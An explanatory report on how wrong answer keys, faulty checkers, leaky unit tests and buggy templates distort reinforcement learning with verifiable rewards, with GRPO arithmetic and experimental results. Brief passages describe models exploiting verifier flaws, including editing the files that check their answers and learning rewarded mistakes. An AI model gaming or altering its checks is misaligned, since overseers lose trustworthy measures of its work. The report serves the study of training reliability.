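# Wrong labels and sudden training collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

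## How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, and reports that the method spread with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, largely because the reward takes little computation and needs no human grader.

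The checks contain mistakes. A stored answer may be wrong, or a test may let a broken program through, and the model then trains on a false verdict. This report examines the claim that a small share of such flawed tasks can ruin a reinforcement learning run but would not ruin supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an older method in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions. Judging that claim requires understanding how a single verdict changes the model.

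### One training step

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to these probabilities. Two attempts at the same task can therefore differ, and RLVR depends on that difference.

A training step begins with a task, such as "What is 3/4 − 1/4?", and a stored reference answer called the answer key, which here is 1/2. The model attempts the task several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one task form a group. A verifier then checks each rollout and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. In mathematics, the verifier usually extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. In programming, it runs the code against a set of unit tests, which feed the program an input and compare the output with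 the expected one. The reward depends only on whether the rollout passes, so a lucky guess gets 1 and sound reasoning with a slip in the last line gets 0.

The standard algorithm for turning these rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They scored the attempts with a learned reward model; RLVR puts a checking program in its place. GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

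A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the rollout's reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight. Suppose two rollouts out of eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in every group add up to zero, so GRPO cannot give one rollout a positive advantage without giving at least one other a negative advantage.

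Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the current model by its probability under the model that sampled it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. GRPO clips its objective to keep one batch of rollouts from moving the model too far. Once the ratio has risen past a small margin above 1 for a token with a positive advantage, or fallen past a small margin below 1 for a token with a negative advantage, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Rad and colleagues, among others, switch this penalty off.

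Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a right rollout is the square root of (number wrong / number right). In a group of eight, a single right rollout gets +2.65, while seven right rollouts get +0.38 each.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero.) *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that ordinary loss and accuracy curves don't reveal this. The model therefore learns from a task only while the verifier marks some attempts correct and others wrong.

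Researchers vary this recipe considerably, which makes their results hard to compare even when they use the same terms. One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, and another, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplified, takes its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward, so a group with equal rewards can still produce a training signal.

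### The same task in supervised fine-tuning

SFT starts from a written solution. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that solution:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | task, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. For a three-token solution with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.03, and most of it comes from the least likely token.

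*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO in the same form. Both adjust the log-probabilities of the tokens in a text, with a weight on each adjustment. SFT takes the text from a fixed dataset and always uses a weight of 1. GRPO takes the text from the model at that step, and its weight, which can be negative, is the advantage plus a correction for the drift penalty.

SFT and RLVR also differ in how much a model can learn from each example. SFT provides a target at every token, while RLVR provides one reward for a whole rollout. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that one of its experiments provided about 320,000 bits over the entire run, based on about 10,000 problems, 32 attempts per problem and one bit per attempt. This is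 an overestimate, because a group of attempts with equal rewards provides no usable information.

In RLVR, a wrong reward can make the model produce the rewarded output more often, so more of the outputs in the next round of checking are like it. Whether this feedback loop starts depends on the error. An SFT dataset has no such loop, because a wrong solution in it keeps the same content and weight on every training pass.

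### Where a wrong reward comes from

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, train models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. If the stored key were 97.637, every correct rollout would get 0. Probably no rollout would produce 97.637 either, so the whole group would get 0 and the task would only waste computing time. A wrong key affects what the model learns only if some rollout matches it, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026). Wrong keys can be very common. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and had to correct 372 of them.

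Even when the key is right, the checker may compare answers to it incorrectly. If the key is 1/2, a checker that compares strings rejects a rollout that ends in 0.5. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which Xin tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

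Test suites tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a rollout's program starts with zero as the largest number so far. For a list of negative numbers, it wrongly returns 0. But if every list in the tests contains a positive number, the program passes and earns the reward. Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

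Another kind of error comes from templates, which are programs that generate many instances of one kind of problem, together with their answers, by varying the numbers. For example, a template's text might read "Pens cost $2 each, with 10% off orders of more than ten pens. What do N pens cost?", while its solution code applies the discount to orders of ten or more. For N = 10, the correct answer is $20, but the code computes $18. If N is spread evenly from 1 to 20, one instance in twenty has a wrong answer key. A model that reads "more than ten" correctly loses the reward on that instance every time, while a model that misreads it as "ten or more" matches the key on all twenty and so earns the highest reward.

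In some coding environments, the model can also edit the files that check its answer, so a verifier that is correct at the start of a rollout may no longer be correct by the end.

### Kinds of error

The training reward is the reward the actual verifier gives. It is wrong when it differs from the true reward, which is what a faultless verifier would give. The true reward depends on what researchers choose to count as correct. Most require only a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi observe that anyone who also wants valid reasoning must count a right answer reached through flawed steps as an error.

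A false positive is a wrong rollout that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct rollout that does not. The false positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. Because the rates have different denominators, many of the rewarded rollouts on a hard task can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. If a model gets 10 of 100 rollouts right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, then 10 correct rollouts and 9 wrong ones earn the reward.

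When all eight rollouts in a GRPO group are wrong, a correct verifier produces no update. But a single false positive gives one of them an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, which pushes the model towards that rollout's wrong answer. When all eight are correct, a single false negative gives one of them an advantage of −2.65.

The effect of such errors over thousands of steps depends on whether they follow a pattern. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the rollout is correct, and not on the task or the rollout's content. For example, a verifier that rejects each correct answer with a probability of 20% makes random errors. Its error rates stay constant throughout training because the model can do nothing to avoid or cause a mistake.

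A systematic error, such as the checker's rejection of decimals, depends on the task or on some property of the rollout. Its error rates can change during training. For example, if the model starts writing fractions instead of decimals, it no longer triggers the error.

Some systematic false positives are exploitable, meaning the model can produce them often enough for training to reinforce them. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built a simple example, a verifier that rewards any output containing a certain word, whether or not the answer is correct. Exploitability depends partly on the model. A gap in a test suite does little damage if the model hardly ever writes a wrong program that passes because of it, but the same gap may matter for a different model, or for the same model later in training.

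All the faults in keys, checkers, tests and templates described above are systematic. A rule-based checker, for example, always gives the same verdict on the same rollout. Zhu and Kang object to experiments that flip rewards at random for this reason. Their objection is reasonable but may not be decisive, because many unrelated faults spread thinly over a dataset could still affect the model much as random errors do.

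### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues classify training runs by how the true reward changes during training. They set the difficulty of their arithmetic problems so that, with an error-free verifier, the true reward of their two main models rose from roughly 0.2 to about 0.9. That rise is normal learning. In a delay, the true reward runs below the normal curve but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off below that. In a collapse, it falls during training and stays low, often close to zero.

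The training reward is not enough to distinguish these cases, since it may climb towards 1 while the model gets worse at the task. Egashira and colleagues could tell them apart because exact arithmetic let them compute both rewards at every step, which most real projects cannot do. A delayed run that stops early also looks just like a plateau, so a lower score after a fixed number of steps does not by itself show that the errors limited how well the model could eventually perform.

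Here, "collapse" means only a lasting fall in the true reward, but the literature also uses the word in other ways. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, has chapters on the collapse of entropy, advantage, strategy and routing. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, can fall while the true reward rises. "Advantage collapse" refers to the uniform group, which ends the learning signal from a task but leaves the model's ability unchanged. Zhu and Kang use "performance collapse of 8–10%" for a model that ended below the one trained on clean data. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, say that training collapses when half of all rewards are flipped. Gupta and Joshi classify that result as a failure to learn, which would be expected because such a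 reward carries no information.

The headline numbers need the same care. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and still got a model nearly as good as one trained without errors. Zhu and Kang replaced answer keys with wrong ones and measured harm from 10% upwards. Their paper, *Noisy Data is Destructive*, appeared within a month of one with a conflicting title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Rad and colleagues had already asked whether errors in the reward change only how fast a model learns or also the final outcome.

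## Random reward errors and why they mostly slow learning

A single wrong verdict can have a large effect within its own group. If a verifier accepts one of eight failed rollouts, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. No rollout in a group of eight can get an advantage above 2.65, so this mistake moves the model as strongly as a first real success on a hard task would. Rejecting one of eight correct rollouts reverses the signs, giving that rollout −2.65 and each of the others +0.38.

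The same mistake has less effect in a mixed group. With two correct rollouts out of eight, a correct verifier gives each of them an advantage of +1.73. If it also accepts one wrong rollout, the two correct ones still get +1.29 each, but so does the wrong one, and the other five get −0.77.

Even at modest error rates, a verifier often makes a mistake in groups where every rollout is wrong. If it accepts 10% of wrong rollouts, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. More than half of these groups then produce an update when they should produce none.

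These updates do limited harm because random errors are equally likely to make the verifier accept any of the wrong rollouts in a failing group. When the verifier accepts one, each rollout has a 1/8 chance of getting +2.65 and a 7/8 chance of getting −0.38, which averages to zero. The errors therefore change the model without moving it in any consistent direction. The consistent part of the update comes from groups that contain both correct and wrong rollouts.

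### How much of the signal survives

Let c be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. A correct rollout earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false positive rate. One line covers both cases:

E[reward | c] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × c

The first term is the same for every rollout, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. What separates correct rollouts from wrong ones is the factor in brackets:

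J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong rollouts more often than correct ones. If a verifier flips each verdict with probability p, both error rates equal p and J is 1 − 2p. Flipping 10% of verdicts therefore leaves 80% of the average difference in reward, and flipping 40% leaves 20%.

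Dividing by the standard deviation changes these figures somewhat. For very large groups, *Rate or Fate?* derives an average gap of J/σ between the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards actually given. If the model solves a task 25% of the time, the gap with a perfect verifier is 1/0.433 = 2.31. Flipping 10% of verdicts reduces it to 0.8/0.458 = 1.75, or 76% of the original.

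Dividing by the standard deviation does not cancel J exactly, because flips don't shrink the rewards. Each reward is still 0 or 1, so the standard deviation stays large while the average difference between correct and wrong rollouts gets smaller. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that the division does cancel J exactly, because multiplying all rewards by 0.8 would also multiply their standard deviation by 0.8. Hou also notes correctly that Adam, the standard routine for turning gradients into weight changes, ignores the overall size of the gradient. But flips weaken the useful part of the gradient and not the random part, and rescaling the whole gradient doesn't restore the balance between them.

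Many real verifiers have a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which gives a J of 0.90. A language model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J was 0.50. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also puts the J of weak but usable test suites well above zero.

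J can be negative on some tasks even when its average is positive. If a task's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct rollout, so FNR is 1 and J equals −FPR. J is then negative if any rollout matches the wrong key and zero otherwise.

### Solutions that compete for probability

J describes only one update. To follow a whole training run, Rad and colleagues first observe that a model's attempts at a task fall into a few recurring kinds of solution. On a word problem about a discount, for example, the model may apply the discount correctly, forget it, or apply it to the wrong amount. Each kind has a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.

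GRPO raises the probability of kinds with an above-average advantage and lowers that of the rest. Biologists describe natural selection with equations of the same form, in which types with above-average fitness spread through a population. Let p be the total probability of all wrong kinds. With one correct and one wrong kind, the equation is:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and t is training time. All the factors except J are positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction:

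- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic push, and p only drifts as chance favours one rollout or another.
- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model collapses.

The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow on tasks the model almost always solves or almost always fails. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes, because the model never samples a correct solution for the verifier to reward. When there are several kinds of correct solution and J is positive, the kind that was most probable at the start eventually displaces the others.

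In this theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and they estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That estimate fits the middle of training better than the end. Late in training, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t² in their equations if the verifier is perfect, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives. Cutting the remaining mistakes to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many. That delay could easily exceed any real training budget.

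The derivation also makes the simplifying assumptions that updates are small and that there is no penalty for drifting from the original model, and it treats each task separately. It further assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of wrong solution. If the verifier systematically favours one kind, that kind can become more common even when the average J is positive.

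### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's three-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and evaluated it on another 594. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct, then changed some at random to produce chosen error rates. Each run made two passes through the training problems, or 1,410 steps, and they averaged the results of five runs per setting.

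| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every case. The experiment gives less evidence about where training would end. Every run with errors finished below the clean run, and although the curves with positive J were rising, Rad and colleagues take no position on the level they would eventually reach.

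The fall at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation predicts, since a J so close to zero should have only a weak effect. As a partial explanation, Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers that hit the length limit. The training software gives these answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 show that J doesn't fully determine how much reward errors hurt training. False positives lowered accuracy by 1.4 points more than false negatives did, because they reward wrong rollouts. Of 100 rollouts at the starting accuracy, about 13 are correct. With a 70% false negative rate, about 4 rollouts are rewarded, all of them correct. With a 70% false positive rate, about 74 are rewarded, of which 61 are wrong.

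In the formula, extra rewards for wrong rollouts increase σ. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the difference is still in the right direction but smaller, at about 0.75 against 0.60, because the high false negative rate leaves nearly three-quarters of groups with no reward.

Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their late-training rates, but those rates imply the opposite, since only false negatives slow the final approach. The early gap explains the difference better. It also implies that which error does more damage depends on task difficulty. On tasks the model usually solves, false negatives should do more damage than false positives at the same J. The advice to worry more about false positives is therefore safest for hard tasks, and this test of it used only one model.

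### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate random reward errors is older than this theory. In May 2025, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a pool of 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO instead of GRPO, four rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. When they flipped a question, they reversed the rewards for all its rollouts, so correct answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1.

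With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, where J is only 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is 0 and the model did not learn. The results cover the first 150 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. At a batch size of 128, those steps cover at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems. Hardly any question can have come up twice, so the model had little chance to learn a particular wrong verdict by repetition.

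Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded phrases such as "We know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

This second experiment makes the first result less impressive. A reward that ignores the answer can take the model from 5% to 70%, so most of that rise doesn't depend on accurate verdicts. Checking answers raised the peak score by 5.6 points, and flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions lowered it by 3.8. Differences between peak scores are rough, but these suggest that the flips removed much of what correct verdicts contributed.

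Tolerance for flipped rewards also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-3B tolerated 40% flips, although it learned more slowly than the 7B model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. That flip rate gives a J of 0.4, which predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the result to Llama's weaker reasoning.

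PPO may have contributed. A weak model fails many questions on all four attempts, and flipping the rewards for such a question rewards four wrong answers. GRPO would learn nothing from that group because its rewards are equal, but PPO can still learn from it. The useful signal from a weak model is already small, so these random updates may overwhelm it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

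Llama's training can also be unstable without injected errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, its average score on a programming task peaked at 0.658 with clean rewards and ended at 0.505. One run with 10% of groups flipped peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. A collapse in a noisy Llama run is therefore weak evidence that the errors caused it.

### Flipping groups and flipping single rollouts

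Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual outputs to slow learning without much effect on the final result. Later work found that flips of individual outputs did more harm than flips of whole questions. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation, sampled 16 rollouts per problem, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed.

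One study compared flipping all the test results in a group with flipping those of individual rollouts. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen's best validation score was 0.891 with group flips and 0.864 with rollout flips, against 0.900 with clean rewards. Zhipu AI's GLM4 9B showed the same pattern, scoring 0.900 with group flips, 0.866 with rollout flips and 0.905 with clean rewards. The ranking is plausible, but the rollout-flip scores come from two runs for Qwen and one for GLM.

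Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If A is the clean advantage and p is the flip rate, the average is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

so the average update keeps its direction as long as p is below 50%. (This holds before clipping and without any extra format penalty.) A group of 16 correct programs is also safe, because flipping it turns 16 equal rewards into 16 other equal rewards, and the advantages stay at zero.

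Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts removes that protection. At a 10% flip rate, 81% of groups of 16 correct programs contain at least one flip. If exactly one program's reward is flipped, that program gets an advantage of about −3.8 even though it is correct. As the model improves, groups in which every program is correct become more common, and so do these meaningless updates. This probably explains much of the difference, although Plesner and colleagues do not claim a cause.

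Their largest set of runs varied the share of flipped groups. At rates from 5% to 20%, the average best score was at most 1.3 points below the clean score of 0.900. The loss was 2 points at 30%, 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. Each average comes from three to six runs, and the uncertainty is larger than the small losses. In a separate comparison at two fixed late checkpoints, the 95% interval for the effect of 20% flips ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

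Even at a 50% error rate, the best score was 0.599, above the starting score of 0.487. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a separate penalty for answers without a proper code block was never flipped, so the model could still learn to format its answers. At a 40% error rate, the share of problems that the model solved on a single attempt fell from 81% to 76%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89%. The errors made the model less reliable without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

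Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of false positives and false negatives separately. Gupta and Joshi cite them as advising practitioners to prioritize precision, meaning to avoid false positives, but the September 2026 revision of the paper no longer supports that reading. In it, Plesner and colleagues prove that swapping the two rates in their design leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged when there are no format penalties, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse.

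Hou ran a smaller test of rollout flips, using GRPO to train OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After 80 steps, two runs with 10% flips had improved 91% and 106% as much as the clean run. With 30% flips, two runs had improved 61% and 83% as much at step 60. Hou had only one clean run for comparison, so the difference between 91% and 106% means little.

The table expresses the other results in the same way, as each model's improvement under flipped rewards divided by its improvement under clean rewards. It uses peak scores for Lv and Plesner, and scores at a fixed step for Rad and Hou.

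| Experiment | Errors | J | Share of clean improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of groups | 0.8 | 98% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of rollouts | 0.8 | 91% |
| Hou, OLMo-2 1B | 10% of rollouts | 0.8 | 91% and 106% |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 0.7 | 73% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 95% |
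| Hou, OLMo-2 1B | 30% of rollouts | 0.4 | 61% and 83% |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% of questions | 0.4 | None (accuracy fell to 0) |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 40% of groups | 0.2 | 80% |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 95% |

J alone doesn't determine the share. At a J of 0.4 or less, the two highest shares, both 95%, come from experiments that flipped whole groups or questions, and in which the model could also improve without accurate verdicts. But Llama's collapse also came from flipping whole questions. A claim such as "RLVR tolerates 40% noise" therefore means little unless it specifies the model, the task and the unit of flipping.

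### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

Most projects train for a fixed number of steps, so slower learning means a lower final score. *VIMPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, flipped 25% of rewards and found that both methods scored lower over the first 200 steps, the only ones it plots. Those steps don't show whether the models would have caught up later. By the rule of thumb that training time grows as 1/J, flipping 25% of verdicts doubles the steps needed and flipping 40% multiplies them by five, not counting the slower progress near the end of training.

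More training steps may not make up for random errors if training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, usually called a KL penalty. The reward pushes the model towards correct solutions while the penalty pulls it back, and accuracy settles where the two balance. Random errors weaken the push but not the pull, so accuracy settles closer to where it started. Rad and colleagues derive this from their equation, and also find that the penalty stops the model from collapsing completely when J is negative.

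El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result for an idealized version of GRPO that fully solves its penalized objective at every round. If s is the original success rate on a task and β is the weight of the penalty, the success rate after the next round is

1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s) × exp(−J / (β × σ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the current success rate. Repeating this calculation leads to a final success rate that is strictly lower with random errors than without them, however long training lasts.

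The proof doesn't establish how much lower the final success rate is, and the gap depends heavily on β. For a task that the model initially solves 25% of the time, a very strong penalty with β = 2 gives a final rate of 48% with clean rewards, 43% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 33% with 30% flipped. With β = 0.05, all three rates exceed 99.9%, so in this idealized setting flipped verdicts cause almost no permanent loss when the penalty is weak.

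El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in real training, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes and no clipping, and that restoring clipping in a short comparison raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points. So the KL penalty is only one possible cause of the losses.

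## Wrong answer keys and the dispute over robustness

Random errors mostly slow learning because they favour no particular wrong answer. A wrong answer key, however, makes the verifier reject every correct rollout and reward the wrong answer in the key every time the task comes up.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. Five rollouts are correct, one gives the wrong answer listed in the wrong key, and two give other wrong answers. The table shows the advantages with the right key, with the wrong key, and with the right key but the rewards reversed, which is how Lv and colleagues flipped a question.

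| Rollouts | Right key | Wrong key | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct | +0.77 | −0.38 | −0.77 |
| One matching the wrong key | −1.29 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Two other wrong answers | −1.29 | −0.38 | +1.29 |

On this one visit, reversed rewards push harder against the correct answer than the wrong key does. But they give all the wrong answers a positive advantage, while the wrong key gives it to only one. If the model sees the task often enough, it can learn to give the key's answer in all eight rollouts. Learning on the task then stops, with a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

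### Active and inactive keys

Yang and colleagues call a wrong key active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot, in which case the task produces no update. Formally, a key is inactive if the model's probability of producing it is zero. Language models give almost any text some small probability, so in practice the distinction is a matter of degree. If each rollout matches the key with probability q, a group of n rollouts contains at least one match with probability

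1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a match. When q is 1%, 8% of groups of eight and 47% of groups of 64 contain one, so larger groups more often activate wrong keys that are rarely matched. A key can also become active during training as the model's answers change.

This dependence on the model makes active keys hard to prepare in advance. Yang and colleagues calculate that if 400 tasks have wrong keys and each rollout has a 50% chance of matching its task's key, there is only a 21% chance that every key matches at least one rollout in its group of eight. They therefore created active keys during training by replacing the right key with a wrong answer from the model's rollouts.

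Training also improved scores less when more of the answer keys were inactive, meaning that the model was unlikely ever to output them. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8 before training to 44.5 with 10% inactive keys, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. Its average on three tests of science and general knowledge was 60.9 with 10% inactive keys and 57.2 with 50%. Making half the keys inactive leaves only 400 useful problems and also roughly halves the number of useful groups in each batch, and these scores don't separate the two effects.

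Active keys do not always win, because all tasks share the model's parameters. An update that improves reasoning on a correctly keyed task can also make the correct answer more likely on a wrongly keyed one. In a run with 50% wrong keys, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose at a similar pace on both kinds of task at first, and that the wrongly keyed tasks fell behind only later. They derive a threshold for the share of wrong keys below which correct answers gain ground even on wrongly keyed tasks:

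threshold = γ × G_clean / (γ × G_clean + G_wrong)

Here γ measures how strongly an update on a clean task carries over to one with a wrong key, and the two G terms are the average sizes of the advantages on each kind of task. If the two G terms are equal, the threshold is 50% when γ is 1 and 20% when γ is 0.25. The proof assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong key. That assumption fails for keys made from a model's most frequent wrong answers, which several of the best-known experiments used.

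### One bad template in fifty

The errors that a faulty template produces are all alike, and an average error rate conceals this. Let w be the share of tasks with wrong keys, and let a be the share of wrong rollouts on those tasks that match the key. If the model's success rate is the same on every task, the false negative rate is w and the false positive rate is w × a. Youden's J, the difference between the acceptance rates of correct and wrong rollouts, is then

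J = 1 − w × (1 + a)

Suppose a dataset has 50 templates with equal numbers of instances, and one template's solution code is always wrong. Over the whole dataset, w is 0.02. If half the wrong rollouts on the bad template match its answer keys, a is 0.5 and the overall J is 0.97. If the errors were random, this would slow training by about 3%. But the errors are all in one template, where w is 1 and J is −0.5, so training there pushes the model towards the faulty method.

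In a dataset of 10,000 tasks, 200 would come from this template. Their keys would all reward the same mistake with different numbers, which is how one would teach a general method, whereas wrong keys on 200 unrelated tasks would reward unrelated mistakes.

The same formula applies to templates whose instances contradict each other. Suppose a template asks for the number of integers "from 1 to N", but its code wrongly leaves out N in half the instances, and the model's only mistake is also to leave out N. Within the template, w is 0.5 and a is 1, so J is 0. The model receives full-sized updates that cancel on average, so it learns nothing consistent about the phrase. If the code is wrong in 60% of instances, J is −0.2 and training favors the wrong reading. If the code leaves out N only when N is even, the model can earn every reward by learning to make the same error.

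Training can teach a misreading even when J is positive inside a template. Suppose the model makes an arithmetic slip in 10% of rollouts on the pens template, and in the rest reads "more than ten" correctly half the time and as "ten or more" the other half. J inside the template is then about 0.79, but the misreading still earns more reward than the correct reading. Training would reduce the arithmetic slips but also teach the misreading.

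These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they don't show whether the damage would spread to other kinds of task. The closest evidence comes from *Mirage or Method?*, in which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on SynLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles of 35 types. Training with incorrect rewards lowered the model's score on BBH, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, from 45.2% to 30.3%, so damage can spread from one dataset to another. Random rewards lowered it almost as far, to 32.7%, which suggests that most of the fall did not depend on rewarding particular wrong answers. The share of incorrect rewards was also far larger than one bad template in fifty.

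In another experiment, the same researchers trained on a single puzzle with a correct answer key. Accuracy improved on puzzles of that type but not on other types. If mistakes spread the way skills do, most of the damage from one bad template would be limited to problems of the same type.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

The dispute over how much wrong keys matter began in June 2025, when Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve greatly without correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical pretraining, for 300 GRPO steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

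| Type of reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key | it matches the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong key | it matches that most common answer, on tasks where the answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss succeeds | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

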